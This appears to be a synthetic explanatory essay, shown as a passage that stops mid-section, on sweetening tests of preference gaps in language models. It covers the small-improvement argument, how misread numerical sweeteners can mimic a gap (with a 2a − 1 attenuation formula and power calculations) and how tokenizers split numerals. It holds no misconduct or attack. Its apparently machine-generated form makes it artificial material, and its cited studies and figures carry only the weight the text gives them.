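# Number-reading errors in language models as a confound in sweetening tests of preference

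## What a sweetening test shows and what it assumes

A sweetening test is a way to find out how an agent values two options when it favours neither. The tester slightly improves one option, for instance by adding a little money, and checks whether the agent's choice changes. This improvement is called the sweetener, and A+ stands for option A with the sweetener added. If the agent valued the two options equally, it should now choose the improved one. If its choice doesn't change, it may be unable to rank them.

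The sweetening test began in philosophy as an argument about human choice. Researchers now put related questions to language models to learn whether the models have anything like stable values. In these questions, the sweetener is often just a slightly larger number. Philosophers had little reason to worry about whether people could read the number, but a language model might misread it or give it no weight, and either may also leave the model's choice unchanged.

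### The small-improvement argument

The philosopher Ruth Chang (2015), in *Featured Philosopher*, illustrates the argument with a choice between working as an investment banker and working as a graphic artist, described so that neither job is better. The bank then adds $500 a month to its offer. The banking job is now better than it was, but it may still not be better than the artist's job.

In her academic treatment, Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, credits Ronald de Sousa with introducing the argument, and Joseph Raz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong with taking it up later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Incommensurable Values* traces the version about preferences further back, to a hint in Leonard Savage's work of 1954 and to a version that R. Duncan Luce published in 1958 and attributed to Howard Raiffa. Put in terms of preference, the steps are these:

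1. The agent prefers neither A to B nor B to A.
2. The agent prefers A+ to A.
3. The agent does not prefer A+ to B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good to the agent.

To see why the conclusion follows, suppose A and B were equally good. The agent prefers A+ to A, so it should also prefer A+ to any option exactly as good as A. That includes B, which contradicts step 3. In the notation of decision theory, where ≻ means "is preferred to" and ∼ means "is equally good as", A+ ≻ A and A ∼ B imply A+ ≻ B.

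Someone who cannot choose between two jobs might find them equally good or might be unable to rank them, and step 1 fits both. Only the third step, in which a raise for one job still doesn't settle the choice, rules out equality.

Indifference means that two options are equally good to the agent, so any improvement to one, however small, makes it preferred. In a preference gap, the agent prefers neither option but the two are not equally good to it, so a small improvement to one need not make it preferred. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) defines the gap using the relation "at least as preferred as". If the agent is indifferent between A and B, each is at least as preferred as the other, whereas in a preference gap neither is.

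Caspar Hare, a philosopher at MIT, called an attitude of this kind "insensitive to mild sweetening". *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) describes it with four items rather than three. The agent has no preference between A and B, prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, and still has no preference between A+ and B or between A and B+. MIT News' *How we (should) decide* reports his example of a choice between careers in journalism and physics, where the sweetener is an extra $50 a year for the journalist.

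Sweetening both sides is useful in practice. Suppose a tester sweetens only A and the agent still does not turn to it. Perhaps the agent preferred B slightly all along, by more than the sweetener is worth. In that case B+ would win easily against A, and the second comparison would expose the mistake. For an agent that chooses without noise, the predictions look like this:

| Choice offered | If the agent is indifferent between A and B | If there is a gap wider than the sweetener |
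|---|---|---|
| A or B | No preference | No preference |
| A+ or B | A+ | No preference |
| A or B+ | B+ | No preference |
| A+ or A | A+ | A+ |

Chang imagines adding money to one career until it is clearly better than a very different career, and taking money away until it is clearly worse. Somewhere in between, it is neither better nor worse. If the two careers were exactly equally good at that point, fifty cents more would make the first one better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a single dollar would separate a better career from a worse one. Chang finds that implausible for options so unlike each other. On this view, there is a range of amounts over which neither career is better, so a sweetener can be too small to settle a choice that a large enough one would settle.

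### Doubts about the inference

The argument has an unlisted premise, transitivity, which is the principle that preferences carry over along a chain. Raleigh points out in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that the move from A+ ≻ A and A ∼ B to A+ ≻ B is a form of transitivity. Someone who insists that any two options must be ranked or equal can accept steps 1 to 3, conclude that A and B are equally good, and reject transitivity. The pattern of choices gives no reason to favour either a preference gap or a failure of transitivity. Raleigh also cites an experiment by Messerli and Reuter suggesting that a significant majority of people would violate transitivity in such cases. Reporting a preference gap from a sweetening test therefore assumes that the subject's preferences are transitive.

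Another doubt is that careers are hard to compare, so a person who sees no winner may simply be unsure which is better. Chang answers with a simpler case. A person tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and likes neither better. She would prefer a slightly more fragrant cup of the tea to the first cup of tea, but she still wouldn't like it better than the coffee. She knows everything relevant, and she is the authority on what tastes better to her. A sweetener can also be too small for an agent to notice, as Chang allows for a single added grain of sugar. An unchanged choice then reflects the limits of the agent's discrimination rather than a gap.

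Most of this debate is about steps 1 and 3, and hardly anyone disputes step 2. In the passage of de Sousa's 1974 paper that Raleigh quotes, a woman is torn between her virtue and $1,000, and remains torn when the sum rises to $1,500. De Sousa takes it as obvious that "everyone prefers $1,500 to $1,000". That seems fair for a human adult, but a tester has to check whether it is true of a language model.

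### Putting the test to a language model

The tester describes the options in a prompt. In this report's running example, the options are two job offers, each paying £42,000 a year. Offer A is a post as a scheduling analyst in a hospital, with fixed hours. Offer B is a post as an exhibitions assistant in a museum, with irregular hours and some travel. In the sweetened version, the hospital raises its salary to £42,500, an increase of about 1.2%, and everything else stays the same.

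The comparisons of A with B and of A+ with B go in separate conversations. A model that could see its earlier answer might repeat it to be consistent, and one that saw both of the bank's offers might guess the purpose of the test. But separating the comparisons means that the model is not told the bank has just raised its offer, which the person in Chang's story knows. The model can compare the £42,500 only with the rival's £42,000.

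One answer per prompt is rarely enough, because language models usually draw their answers at random from a set of probabilities, and the same prompt can produce the hospital on one run and the museum on the next. The tester therefore runs each prompt many times and compares the share of runs that choose a given option under each prompt. With a hundred runs of each prompt and shares near one half, the difference between the two shares has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so a move from 50% to 56% could easily be due to chance.

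If the developer exposes the model's logits, the raw scores it gives to each possible next piece of text, the tester can use them to calculate the choice probabilities directly. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses this method. According to the paper, an indifferent model with no bias towards the option listed first should give each of the two labels half of the choice probability. Many testers also swap the order of the options, since a model may favour whichever comes first. However, a model with a preference gap may also split its choices evenly, so testers need the sweetener to distinguish a preference gap from indifference.

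If a model is indifferent between the hospital and the museum and chooses without noise, raising the hospital offer should move its share of choices all the way to 100%. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* instead treats choice probabilities as the result of underlying utilities, and in a choice model of that type a small gain in utility brings only a small gain in probability. An indifferent model might then pick the £42,500 offer over the museum only somewhat more than half the time. The choice between the raised hospital offer (A+) and the original (A) gives a rough estimate of the shift to expect. If the hospital and the museum have the same utility, A+ should beat the museum about as often as it beats A.

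The answer format also matters. A forced choice, in which the model must name one of the two options, yields clean data, but a single forced answer looks the same whether it comes from a firm preference, indifference or a preferential gap. *Do LLMs have stable preferences?* used both a forced format and a free-text format in which a model could decline to pick. It worded each comparison five ways to guard against the effect of any one phrasing.

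Adding explicit answers such as "equal" and "cannot decide" might be a quicker way to tell indifference from a gap. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) offered 24 language models the extra answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends". When the models compared abstract values, they gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. Forced choice had evidently been hiding a good deal of neutrality. But the experiment used deterministic decoding, which always returns the model's top-scoring answer, so its results cannot show how a model's choices would split over repeated runs.

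A tester also cannot take the added answers at face value. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) gave models lists of other agents' preferences and asked questions about them, some of which were unanswerable. On one type of question, the option "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise the unanswerable cases, but it led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to choose that option even where the answer was determined. Both models are now old, and the questions were not about the models' own preferences, but offering an opt-out can evidently lead a model to choose it even when another answer is correct. The sweetener provides a check on this, because a model that really counts A+ as better than A cannot be right to answer "equal" both for A against B and for A+ against B.

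### What the test assumes about numbers

That last condition is step 2 of the argument, and for a numerical sweetener it requires three assumptions: the model registers the amount, it reads the direction of the change correctly, and it counts more as better. If any of them fails, an unchanged choice is no longer evidence of a gap. Suppose the model treats £42,500 and £42,000 as the same. Then A+ is as good to it as A, and if A is as good as B, so is A+. The model shows no preference between the hospital and the museum, whichever offers the raise, just as it would with a gap, even though it is indifferent and its preferences are transitive. Only the choice between A+ and A would distinguish the two cases, since a model with a gap would still prefer A+.

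Before a language model reads a text, a program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or short runs of digits. The model receives a sequence of codes for these tokens rather than a string of characters. A salary such as £42,500 can therefore arrive in several pieces. To register the amount, the model has to work out its size from the pieces and their order. It has no built-in number line and has learned to do this from examples of text.

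Mistaking the direction of a change is a more serious problem. In a second version of the job offers, both employers pay £42,000 and contribute 9.11% of salary to a pension, and the hospital then raises its contribution to 9.8%. The raise is worth £289.80 a year. But a model that takes 9.11 for the larger number, perhaps because 11 is larger than 8 or because version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.8, would read the raise as a cut. An indifferent model that made this mistake every time would choose the museum. One that made it only on some runs would choose the museum on those runs and the hospital on the others, which would shrink the measured effect of the sweetener, possibly to nothing.

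Reasoning mode can affect whether a model makes such a mistake. In this mode, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so it can compare 9.80 with 9.11 explicitly. With the mode off, it answers directly. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) gave language models systematically varied versions of the same forced choices and found the models less incoherent when they had time to reason. This finding concerns the coherence of values and does not establish that reasoning corrects number-reading errors, but it is reason enough to report whether reasoning mode was on and not to pool results across the two settings.

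A model can also read both numbers correctly and still not treat the larger one as better. A higher pension contribution is a gain if the employer pays it, but if it comes out of the employee's salary it means less money this month, and a sensible reader might be unsure whether that is better. The prompt therefore has to say who pays. Chang reports a related objection to her example of a lawyer's raise. Stephen Schiffer and Richard Warner suggested that an extra $1,000 might make the job better as a legal career without making it better as a career. She replies by comparing two legal careers, so that the money and the choice are judged by the same standard. For the job offers, the tester can state that standard in the prompt, for instance by asking which offer is better for an applicant who wants a higher income and also cares about the work. A model asked only which job it would prefer for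 itself may reasonably give £500 no weight, since it will never receive the salary.

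## How a misread amount imitates a preference gap

In most experiments, faulty measurement makes researchers miss real effects. *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives* gives an example from workplace medicine. Suppose 20% of workers face a hazard that raises their risk of lung cancer by 50%. If researchers correctly classify only 80% of the exposed workers and 80% of the unexposed ones, they will observe an increase of about 20%, which is small enough to overlook.

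In a sweetening test, the tester reports a preference gap when the sweetener seems to do nothing. A misread amount that hides the sweetener's effect therefore leads researchers to claim too much, even though missing an effect is normally considered a cautious error.

### Two routes for the error

In the running example, the prompt for A+ against B contains both the hospital's raised salary of £42,500 and the museum's £42,000, so the model can compare them directly. A reading error here means the model puts the two salaries in the wrong order or treats them as equal.

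Now suppose the museum offers a rent-free flat and a small allowance instead of a salary. The model sees the hospital's salary as £42,000 in one prompt and £42,500 in another, and never compares the two. Only the tester compares them, by checking whether the hospital's share of choices went up. The share goes up only if the model rates £42,500 as a slightly better salary than £42,000 when it sees each figure alone.

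This second route is probably harder. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, trained linear predictors to recover the size of a number from the internal activity of small open models. For one of them, Mistral-7B, the median error was about 2.3% on simple artificial prompts and 19% on scientific papers, both larger than the hospital's 1.2% raise. When two numbers differed by less than about 15%, comparing the separate estimates did no better than chance. But a predictor trained to pick the larger number from the model's internal state after it had read both was right more than 90% of the time.

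These models are old and small, and the estimates include the predictors' own errors, so a current model may read single amounts much more precisely. But a tester can't assume that a model that ranks two salaries correctly side by side will also respond to the difference when it sees each one alone.

Putting both figures in one prompt does not always solve the problem. If the museum pays £39,000 and the hospital's offer rises from £42,000 to £42,500, the hospital pays more both before and after the raise. A model that registered only which salary was higher would get the order right every time and still show no shift in its choices. Starting both offers at the same salary avoids this.

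### How much of the shift survives

Simple arithmetic shows how far reading errors weaken the test. Let d be the change that a correctly read raise makes to the probability that the model chooses the hospital. If the raise takes that probability from 50% to 70%, d is 0.20. Let r be the share of readings in which the model mistakes the raise for a cut, and u the share in which it sees no change. The share of correct readings is then 1 − r − u.

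Assume that a reversed reading moves the choice as far as a correct one, in the opposite direction, and that an unread raise doesn't move it at all. The expected shift is then:

(1 − r − u)d + r(−d) + u(0) = (1 − u − 2r)d

A reversal costs twice as much as a missed raise because it replaces a gain of d with a loss of d.

The tester cannot see r or u directly but can ask a numeracy probe, a question with a correct answer, such as which of the two salaries is higher. The model answers correctly when it reads the amounts correctly and wrongly when it reverses them. If it sees no difference, suppose that it guesses and is right half the time. Its accuracy on the probe, a, is then:

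a = (1 − r − u) + u/2 = 1 − r − u/2

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives 1 − u − 2r, the same factor as before. The expected shift is therefore (2a − 1)d. The tester needs to know only the accuracy, not whether the mistakes are reversals or missed raises. At 50% accuracy the shift disappears, whether the model reverses half of the raises or notices none of them.

A model may guess by position instead of at random. Yuchi and colleagues found that Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B almost always named the second number in the question, whatever the numbers were. A model with that habit scores 50%, the same as random guessing, if the tester asks every question in both orders.

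In the table, d is 0.20 and the model misses no raises (u = 0). The last column shows how many runs of each prompt the tester needs for an 80% chance of detecting the shift.

| Share of readings reversed (r) | Probe accuracy (a) | Expected shift | Runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.20 | 98 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.18 | 121 |
| 0.20 | 80% | 0.12 | 272 |
| 0.45 | 55% | 0.02 | 9,800 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
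| 1 | 0% | −0.20 | 98 |

If a model reverses every reading, the tester will notice that something is wrong. Error rates near one half are more likely to mislead, because the model then appears indifferent to £500.

The factor 2a − 1 is a special case of Youden's J, a measure from medical statistics that equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test detects, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears. If both equal a, J is 2a − 1. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) gives formulas for clinical trials, which imply that these errors multiply the difference between two groups of patients by J, provided the error rates are the same in both groups. In a trial of sildenafil (Viagra), a questionnaire with a J of 0.85 classified 48% of men on the drug and 14% on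 placebo as having normal function. After correction, the shares were 43% and 2%.

Economists have a similar result for yes-or-no choices. Meyer and Mittag, in *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, credit Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998) with showing that, if the errors are unrelated to the other variables, observed effects differ from true ones in proportion to the sum of the two misclassification probabilities. When each probability is 1 − a, the remaining share of the effect is again 2a − 1.

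The medical and economic cases differ from this one because the error there occurs in recording a choice or outcome. A language model misreads the amount before it chooses, so the arithmetic also needs an assumption about how a misread amount affects the choice.

The observed shift is the product of d and 2a − 1, both of which are unknown. It will be near zero if d is near zero, as with a preference gap, or if 2a − 1 is near zero. More choices between the hospital and the museum cannot distinguish these explanations, so the tester needs to measure separately how well the model reads the amounts.

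### How many runs the test needs

When choices are close to evenly split, the number of runs needed per prompt is about 3.92 divided by the square of the shift. This assumes an 80% chance of detecting the shift and the usual two-sided significance threshold of 5%. The 3.92 is 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 2 accounts for noise from both prompts, 0.25 is the variance of a single fifty-fifty choice, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the threshold and the chance of detection. A shift half as large therefore needs four times as many runs.

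Suppose a tester expects a shift of 0.20 and runs each prompt 98 times, but the model reverses 45% of its readings. The reversals reduce the shift to 0.02, which the test has only about a 6% chance of detecting, barely more than the 5% chance of a false alarm. An indifferent model would therefore look like a model with a gap in about 94 of every 100 such tests.

A test can tolerate more error when the effect it is looking for is larger. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* considered a trial of 2,512 patients in which software would determine each patient's outcome from medical records. With perfect software, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.4 percentage points. With sensitivity and specificity both at 80%, the smallest difference it could detect with the same probability was still under 10 points, which is consistent with dividing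 5.4 by J (0.6) to get 9. A doctor may well hope for a treatment effect of that size, but a sweetener has to be small to reveal a preference gap.

Extra runs also don't identify the cause of the shift. After 9,800 runs of each prompt, the tester could be fairly confident that the shift was about 0.02, but it might come from a model that always reads the raise correctly and gives it little weight, or from one that gives it considerable weight but often reads it as a cut.

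Repeating one prompt doesn't average out the reading errors either. With reasoning mode off, a model processes the same text in largely the same way each time, and the randomness comes from sampling the answer. If it misreads £42,500 in a prompt, it will probably misread it on every run. The share r is then better understood as a share across many amounts and wordings. With reasoning mode on, the written steps can differ between runs, so the same prompt may produce both correct and reversed readings. In either case, a thousand runs spread over fifty pairs of amounts give more information than a thousand runs of one pair.

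### What experiments with people have found

Measurement error also distorts experiments on human preferences, where it can weaken estimated effects and bias correlations. In *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019) replicated three classic experiments using repeated surveys of Caltech students, who were paid for their choices. They found that the results changed substantially once they allowed for measurement error.

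People also respond too weakly to changes in amounts. Enke, Graeber and colleagues ran 30 experiments on economic decisions for *Behavioral Attenuation* (2024). In 93% of them, people who were less sure of their decisions responded less to changes in the quantities that should have mattered. Where a problem had an objectively right answer, the response was always smaller than it should have been. A weak response to money therefore doesn't necessarily mean weak interest in it.

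The closest human precedent for pairing a preference test with a numeracy probe is *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (Witzig, 2024), in which 300 students chose repeatedly between keeping one amount of money and giving another amount to someone else. A randomly assigned half saw plain amounts, while the rest saw each amount as two numbers to add up, such as €3.52 + €1.14 instead of €4.66. All the students then saw the same amounts again and had to say whether one number was larger than half of the other, a question with a right answer.

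The sums reduced accuracy in the number task from 97.0% to 92.3%. They also made students' choices about money depend less on the amounts. When keeping the money meant getting nothing, students kept it 1.0% of the time with plain amounts and 3.2% with sums. When the amount for themselves was larger, they kept it 98.4% of the time with plain amounts and 95.5% with sums. Because students were randomly assigned to a format, the difference comes from how hard the amounts were to read, not from how generous the students were.

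The errors were also biased in one direction. Students who saw sums kept the money in 42.9% of choices overall, compared with 45.2% for the others, so the extra arithmetic made them look more generous. Witzig found a similar bias in the number task, where generosity played no part. In a sweetening test, a bias that is equally strong in both prompts disappears when the tester subtracts one share from the other. A bias that appears only when the two salaries differ would remain, and could look like an effect of the sweetener or cancel a real one.

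### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that the errors a model makes on the numeracy probe carry over to its choices. In people, such errors carry over only partly. In Witzig's experiment, a student who judged the first number larger in a given comparison was 4.8 percentage points more likely to have kept the money in the matching choice, after allowing for differences between students and between amounts.

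A language model may be worse at answering questions about numbers than at using them. Yuchi and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580, and it named the larger one only 55% of the time. A predictor trained on the model's internal activity identified the larger one 95% of the time. With d at 0.20, the formula gives a shift of 0.02 at 55% accuracy and 0.18 at 95%. The experiment did not establish which information the model would use when choosing between options, so direct questions could greatly underestimate how accurately it reads amounts when it chooses.

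A probe that asks which salary is higher could also overestimate how well the model reads salaries when choosing a job, because the question directs it to the two figures, while a job description surrounds them with duties, hours and travel. A model could pass the probe and then barely take account of the salary in its choice. The probe is more informative if it shows the complete job descriptions and changes only the question at the end.

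Error rates can differ sharply even between tasks that look alike. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied language models that mark other models' answers as right or wrong. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when it marked answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.09 when it marked answers from Gemma 3 12B. Using one set of error rates to correct both models' scores there produced a confident estimate with the wrong sign, so the less accurate model seemed more accurate. A tester who measures accuracy on salaries and assumes it also holds for pension rates takes a similar risk.

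The risk is greatest when J is small, because correcting a result means dividing by J, which magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Cappelleri and Chambers corrected a second questionnaire measure, whose J was 0.47, and got 116.5 successes among 112 men. If the probe accuracy is close to 50%, dividing the observed shift by 2a − 1 is unlikely to give a useful estimate.

The errors may also depend on the options. For example, a model might misread the raise more often when the hospital comes second in the prompt. In the 2017 version of their paper, Meyer and Mittag found that errors related to other variables still weakened effects in most situations. But wrongly restricting how the errors relate to those variables made the bias worse for every estimator they examined. Measuring probe accuracy separately for each order of the options would show whether misreading depends on the order.

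The assumption that a reversed reading moves the choice as far as a correct one is reasonable when the choices are evenly split, but not when the model already favours one option. Suppose a correct reading of the raise multiplies the odds of choosing the hospital by a fixed factor, enough to move the probability from 50% to 70%, and a reversed reading divides the odds by the same factor. If the probability starts at 90%, a correct reading raises it by 5.5 points to 95.5%, while a reversed reading lowers it by 10.6 points to 79.4%. Reversing about 34% of readings would then reduce the average shift to zero, compared with 50% when the choices start even.

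The same assumption is doubtful when the model reads the two amounts in separate prompts. Suppose its readings of single salaries had the 2.3% median error that the predictor had for Mistral-7B, and that these errors were independent and followed a bell curve. It would then read £42,500 as less than £42,000 about 40% of the time, and by the formula the shift would shrink by four fifths. But many of the correctly ordered readings would greatly exaggerate the raise. Over a large set of salaries, these exaggerations would roughly balance the reversals, so the average shift could barely change even though the result for any single pair would be close to meaningless. The formula is therefore a better guide when both figures are in the same prompt.

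### Errors that hide a real gap

If a model has a genuine gap, d is already zero, so reading errors can't shrink it. A model that misses the raise or reads it as an equally small cut still has no preference between the hospital and the museum. But if it exaggerates the raise enough, it may prefer the option with the raise, and the test will then miss the gap.

Suppose the gap is wide enough that no raise below £2,000 settles the choice. If the model swaps two digits and reads £42,500 as £45,200, the raise appears to be £3,200 and the model chooses the hospital. If this happened in 30% of readings and the model otherwise split its choices evenly, the hospital's share would rise from 50% to 65%. About 174 runs of each prompt would give an 80% chance of detecting the change, and a tester who detected it would wrongly conclude that the model had been indifferent.

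A probe that asks only which salary is higher would not catch this mistake. £45,200 is more than £42,000, so the model would answer correctly every time. The tester would also have to ask how much higher the salary is.

Some exaggeration could come from the way models represent numbers. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, measured the distances between whole numbers in the internal representations of six small models. The distances broadly followed the ratio between the numbers, with an extra jump between numbers on opposite sides of 10 or 100, where numbers gain a digit. The effect was about 4 to 13 times as strong at 100 as at 10. Token count can't fully explain the jump, because the two Llama models showed it at 10 even though their tokenizer encodes 9 and 10 as one token each.

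These measurements are of distances inside the models and do not by themselves show whether the jump would affect a choice between jobs. But they are a reason to be wary of a sweetener that adds a digit. Raising a salary from £99,500 to £100,000 is a gain of 0.5%, and raising the hospital's pension contribution from 9.8% to 10% is worth £84 a year, yet a model might treat either as a much bigger improvement. The raise from £42,000 to £42,500 does not add a digit.

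## Choosing and writing the sweetener: how numerals are split into tokens

A language model's tokenizer splits a salary of £42,500 into several tokens, and where it splits the number depends on the model and on how the tester writes the amount. Testers can rarely change the tokenizer, but they can choose amounts and formats that the model is less likely to misread.

### How tokenizers cut numerals

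Tokenizers learn most of their tokens by merging characters that often appear together in text. When developers also use this process for numbers, it splits them erratically. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, found that GPT-3's tokenizer had single tokens for some three-digit numbers but not others, with no clear pattern.

Many later tokenizers split numerals by a fixed rule. The simplest rule gives every digit its own token. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 tokenizers and found this rule in those of Qwen 3, Gemma 2 and Phi-3. The tokenizers of Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o instead split a run of digits into groups of up to three. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight models also have tokens for all numbers of up to three digits.

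A tokenizer that splits numerals into groups of three digits can start from either end. GPT-4o's tokenizer starts from the left, so 42500 becomes 425 and 00. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a tokenizer that starts from the right, so 1234567 becomes 1, 234 and 567. The last group then always holds the hundreds, tens and units, and the group before it holds the thousands.

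The table shows how these published rules split the amounts in the running example, with the pound and per cent signs left out. Dots separate the tokens.

| Amount as written | One digit per token | Threes from the left | Threes from the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42000 | 4 · 2 · 0 · 0 · 0 | 420 · 00 | 42 · 000 |
| 42500 | 4 · 2 · 5 · 0 · 0 | 425 · 00 | 42 · 500 |
| 42,500 | 4 · 2 · , · 5 · 0 · 0 | 42 · , · 500 | 42 · , · 500 |
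| 99500 | 9 · 9 · 5 · 0 · 0 | 995 · 00 | 99 · 500 |
| 100000 | 1 · 0 · 0 · 0 · 0 · 0 | 100 · 000 | 100 · 000 |
| 9.11 | 9 · . · 1 · 1 | 9 · . · 11 | 9 · . · 11 |
| 9.8 | 9 · . · 8 | 9 · . · 8 | 9 · . · 8 |
| 9.80 | 9 · . · 8 · 0 | 9 · . · 80 | 9 · . · 80 |

When a tokenizer groups digits from the left, a token's place value depends on how many digits follow it. The salary 100000 begins with the token 100, while the lower salary 99500 begins with 995. A model that gave too much weight to the first token would rank 99500 above 100000. The raise from 42000 to 42500 avoids this problem because both numbers have five digits, so their groups line up.

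A comma makes grouping digits from the left and from the right give the same result, since these tokenizers cut at punctuation. This helps with closed models whose developers don't disclose the tokenizer. If the tokenizer is public, the tester can run the whole prompt through it and check the cuts.

### Commas and addition

Singh and Strouse tested whether grouping digits from the left harms arithmetic. They gave GPT-3.5 a set of 90 addition problems with numbers of seven to nine digits, each preceded by eight worked examples. The model solved 75.6% of them when the numbers had no commas and 97.8% when commas forced the tokenizer to group from the right. With the same change, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 84.4% to 98.9%.

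Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well as commas in the same positions, which suggests that commas did not help simply because they are the familiar way to write large numbers. Separators that preserved the grouping from the left did not help.

The errors were concentrated in problems whose answer had more digits than either of the numbers being added, such as 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. In a larger set of problems, GPT-3.5 solved only 8.25% of this kind when the numbers were written without commas. Grouped from the left, the first number in the example starts with 830 and the answer with 118, so the 8 in 830 stands for millions while the first 1 in 118 stands for tens of millions. The model's wrong answers on these problems almost always had the first three digits right and the fourth, where the second token begins, wrong. When the answer had the same number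 of digits as one of the numbers being added, the model did about equally well with and without commas.

These models are now several generations old. The effect had already weakened in a June 2023 version of GPT-4 but grew again in GPT-4 Turbo. For a sweetening test, the main lesson is to be careful with amounts of different lengths.

### Reading numbers and writing them

In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) argue that tokenization affects arithmetic mainly through the tokens a model has to write. A language model learns by predicting the next token. If 578 is a single token, the model must work out all three digits in one step, and training corrects it only on the number as a whole. If each digit is a token, the model can work out one digit at a time, and training corrects each separately.

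An ordinary model uses the same tokenizer for reading and writing. To test the effects on reading and writing separately, the researchers trained small models from scratch to add three-digit numbers, with each number in the question and in the answer split into digits or kept as one token, in every combination. They wrote the numbers backwards, units first, so that a model could add from left to right without looking ahead for a carry. The table gives the average accuracy of the five best saved versions of each type.

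| Numbers in the question | Number in the answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate digits | Separate digits | 100% |
| Whole numbers | Separate digits | 98.6% |
| Separate digits | Whole number | 98.9% |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 85.3% |

The paper reports that models with the same answer format learned in similar ways, whatever the format of the question. These accuracy figures only partly support that. Among the models that wrote each number whole, those that read numbers as separate digits did much better than those that read them whole, so the question format evidently mattered too.

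The models' internal activity gives clearer support. Just before the answer, linear predictors could recover information about all three of its digits from the models that wrote numbers whole, but could reliably recover only the next digit from the models that wrote numbers one digit at a time.

Singh and Strouse's result may not carry over to a sweetening test. The commas they added changed both the numbers the model read and the number it wrote. In a forced choice with reasoning mode off, the model reads two salaries and writes only a letter. If a tokenizer makes addition harder because it makes numbers harder to write, it does not necessarily make £42,500 harder to read.

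Reading could still be part of the problem. When Singh and Strouse asked GPT-3.5 to put commas only in its answer, it recovered much less of the lost accuracy than when it first repeated the whole problem with commas. In reasoning mode, a model may copy out both salaries before choosing, so how it writes numbers could also affect its choice.

The experiment by Baeumel and colleagues used tiny models and one kind of sum, so it can't show how large the effect is in a commercial model, but it gives testers a reason to report how each model splits numbers. The researchers surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning and found that only 11 mentioned how models split numbers, while 83 compared models that split them differently without saying so. If a sweetener changes Qwen's choices but not Llama's, the tester should consider the different ways the two models split numbers before concluding that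 only Llama has a preference gap.

It is also unclear how much grouping from the right helps in general. For *TokEval*, Meister (2026) trained language models of 1.27 billion parameters with 46 tokenizer configurations. Models whose tokenizers came closer to grouping from the right tended to predict computer code better but score lower on a test of English grammar. Meister traced the grammar result to the algorithms used to build the tokenizers, which differed in more than their treatment of digits.

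### How models represent amounts

Researchers have also studied how models interpret these tokens, and three of their findings matter for choosing a sweetener.

#### Spelling mixes with value

Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. They then tried to predict the ratings from the distance between the numbers on a logarithmic scale, which depends on their ratio, and from edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one numeral into the other.

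Logarithmic distance alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone explained 21%, and the two measures together explained about 73%. When the prompt marked the numbers as integers, edit distance alone still explained 16%, so the context reduced the influence of spelling but didn't remove it.

Spelling also affected the models' choices. The researchers asked for a chemical at, say, 785 parts per million and offered test tubes at 685 or 791. The second is much closer in value, but the first shares more digits with the target. Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong tube 37% of the time with three-digit numbers and 47% with five-digit numbers. The larger Llama 3.1 70B was wrong 11% and 19% of the time, and GPT-4o was wrong fewer than 1% of the time at either length. The researchers chose numbers so that the wrong tube shared more digits with the target, so the error rates would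 be lower for ordinary amounts.

Splitting numerals into tokens differently would not necessarily solve this. Llama 3.1 has a single token for each three-digit number, yet spelling still influenced its choices. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) likewise reports that a linear predictor could recover a number's last digit almost perfectly from GPT-2's representation of the number's single token.

The edit distance from £42,000 to £42,500 is one character, while a £1 cut to £41,999 changes four. A model that relied heavily on spelling might therefore treat the £500 raise as smaller than the £1 cut.

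#### Large numbers lie closer together

On a logarithmic scale, the distance from 10 to 20 equals the distance from 10,000 to 20,000. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, tested whether six small open models represent numbers on such a scale. They took numbers near successive powers of ten, recorded the models' internal activity, and found the direction along which it varied most. They then measured the factor by which the spacing along that direction grew from one power of ten to the next. This factor would be 10 for an evenly spaced number line and 1 for a logarithmic one.

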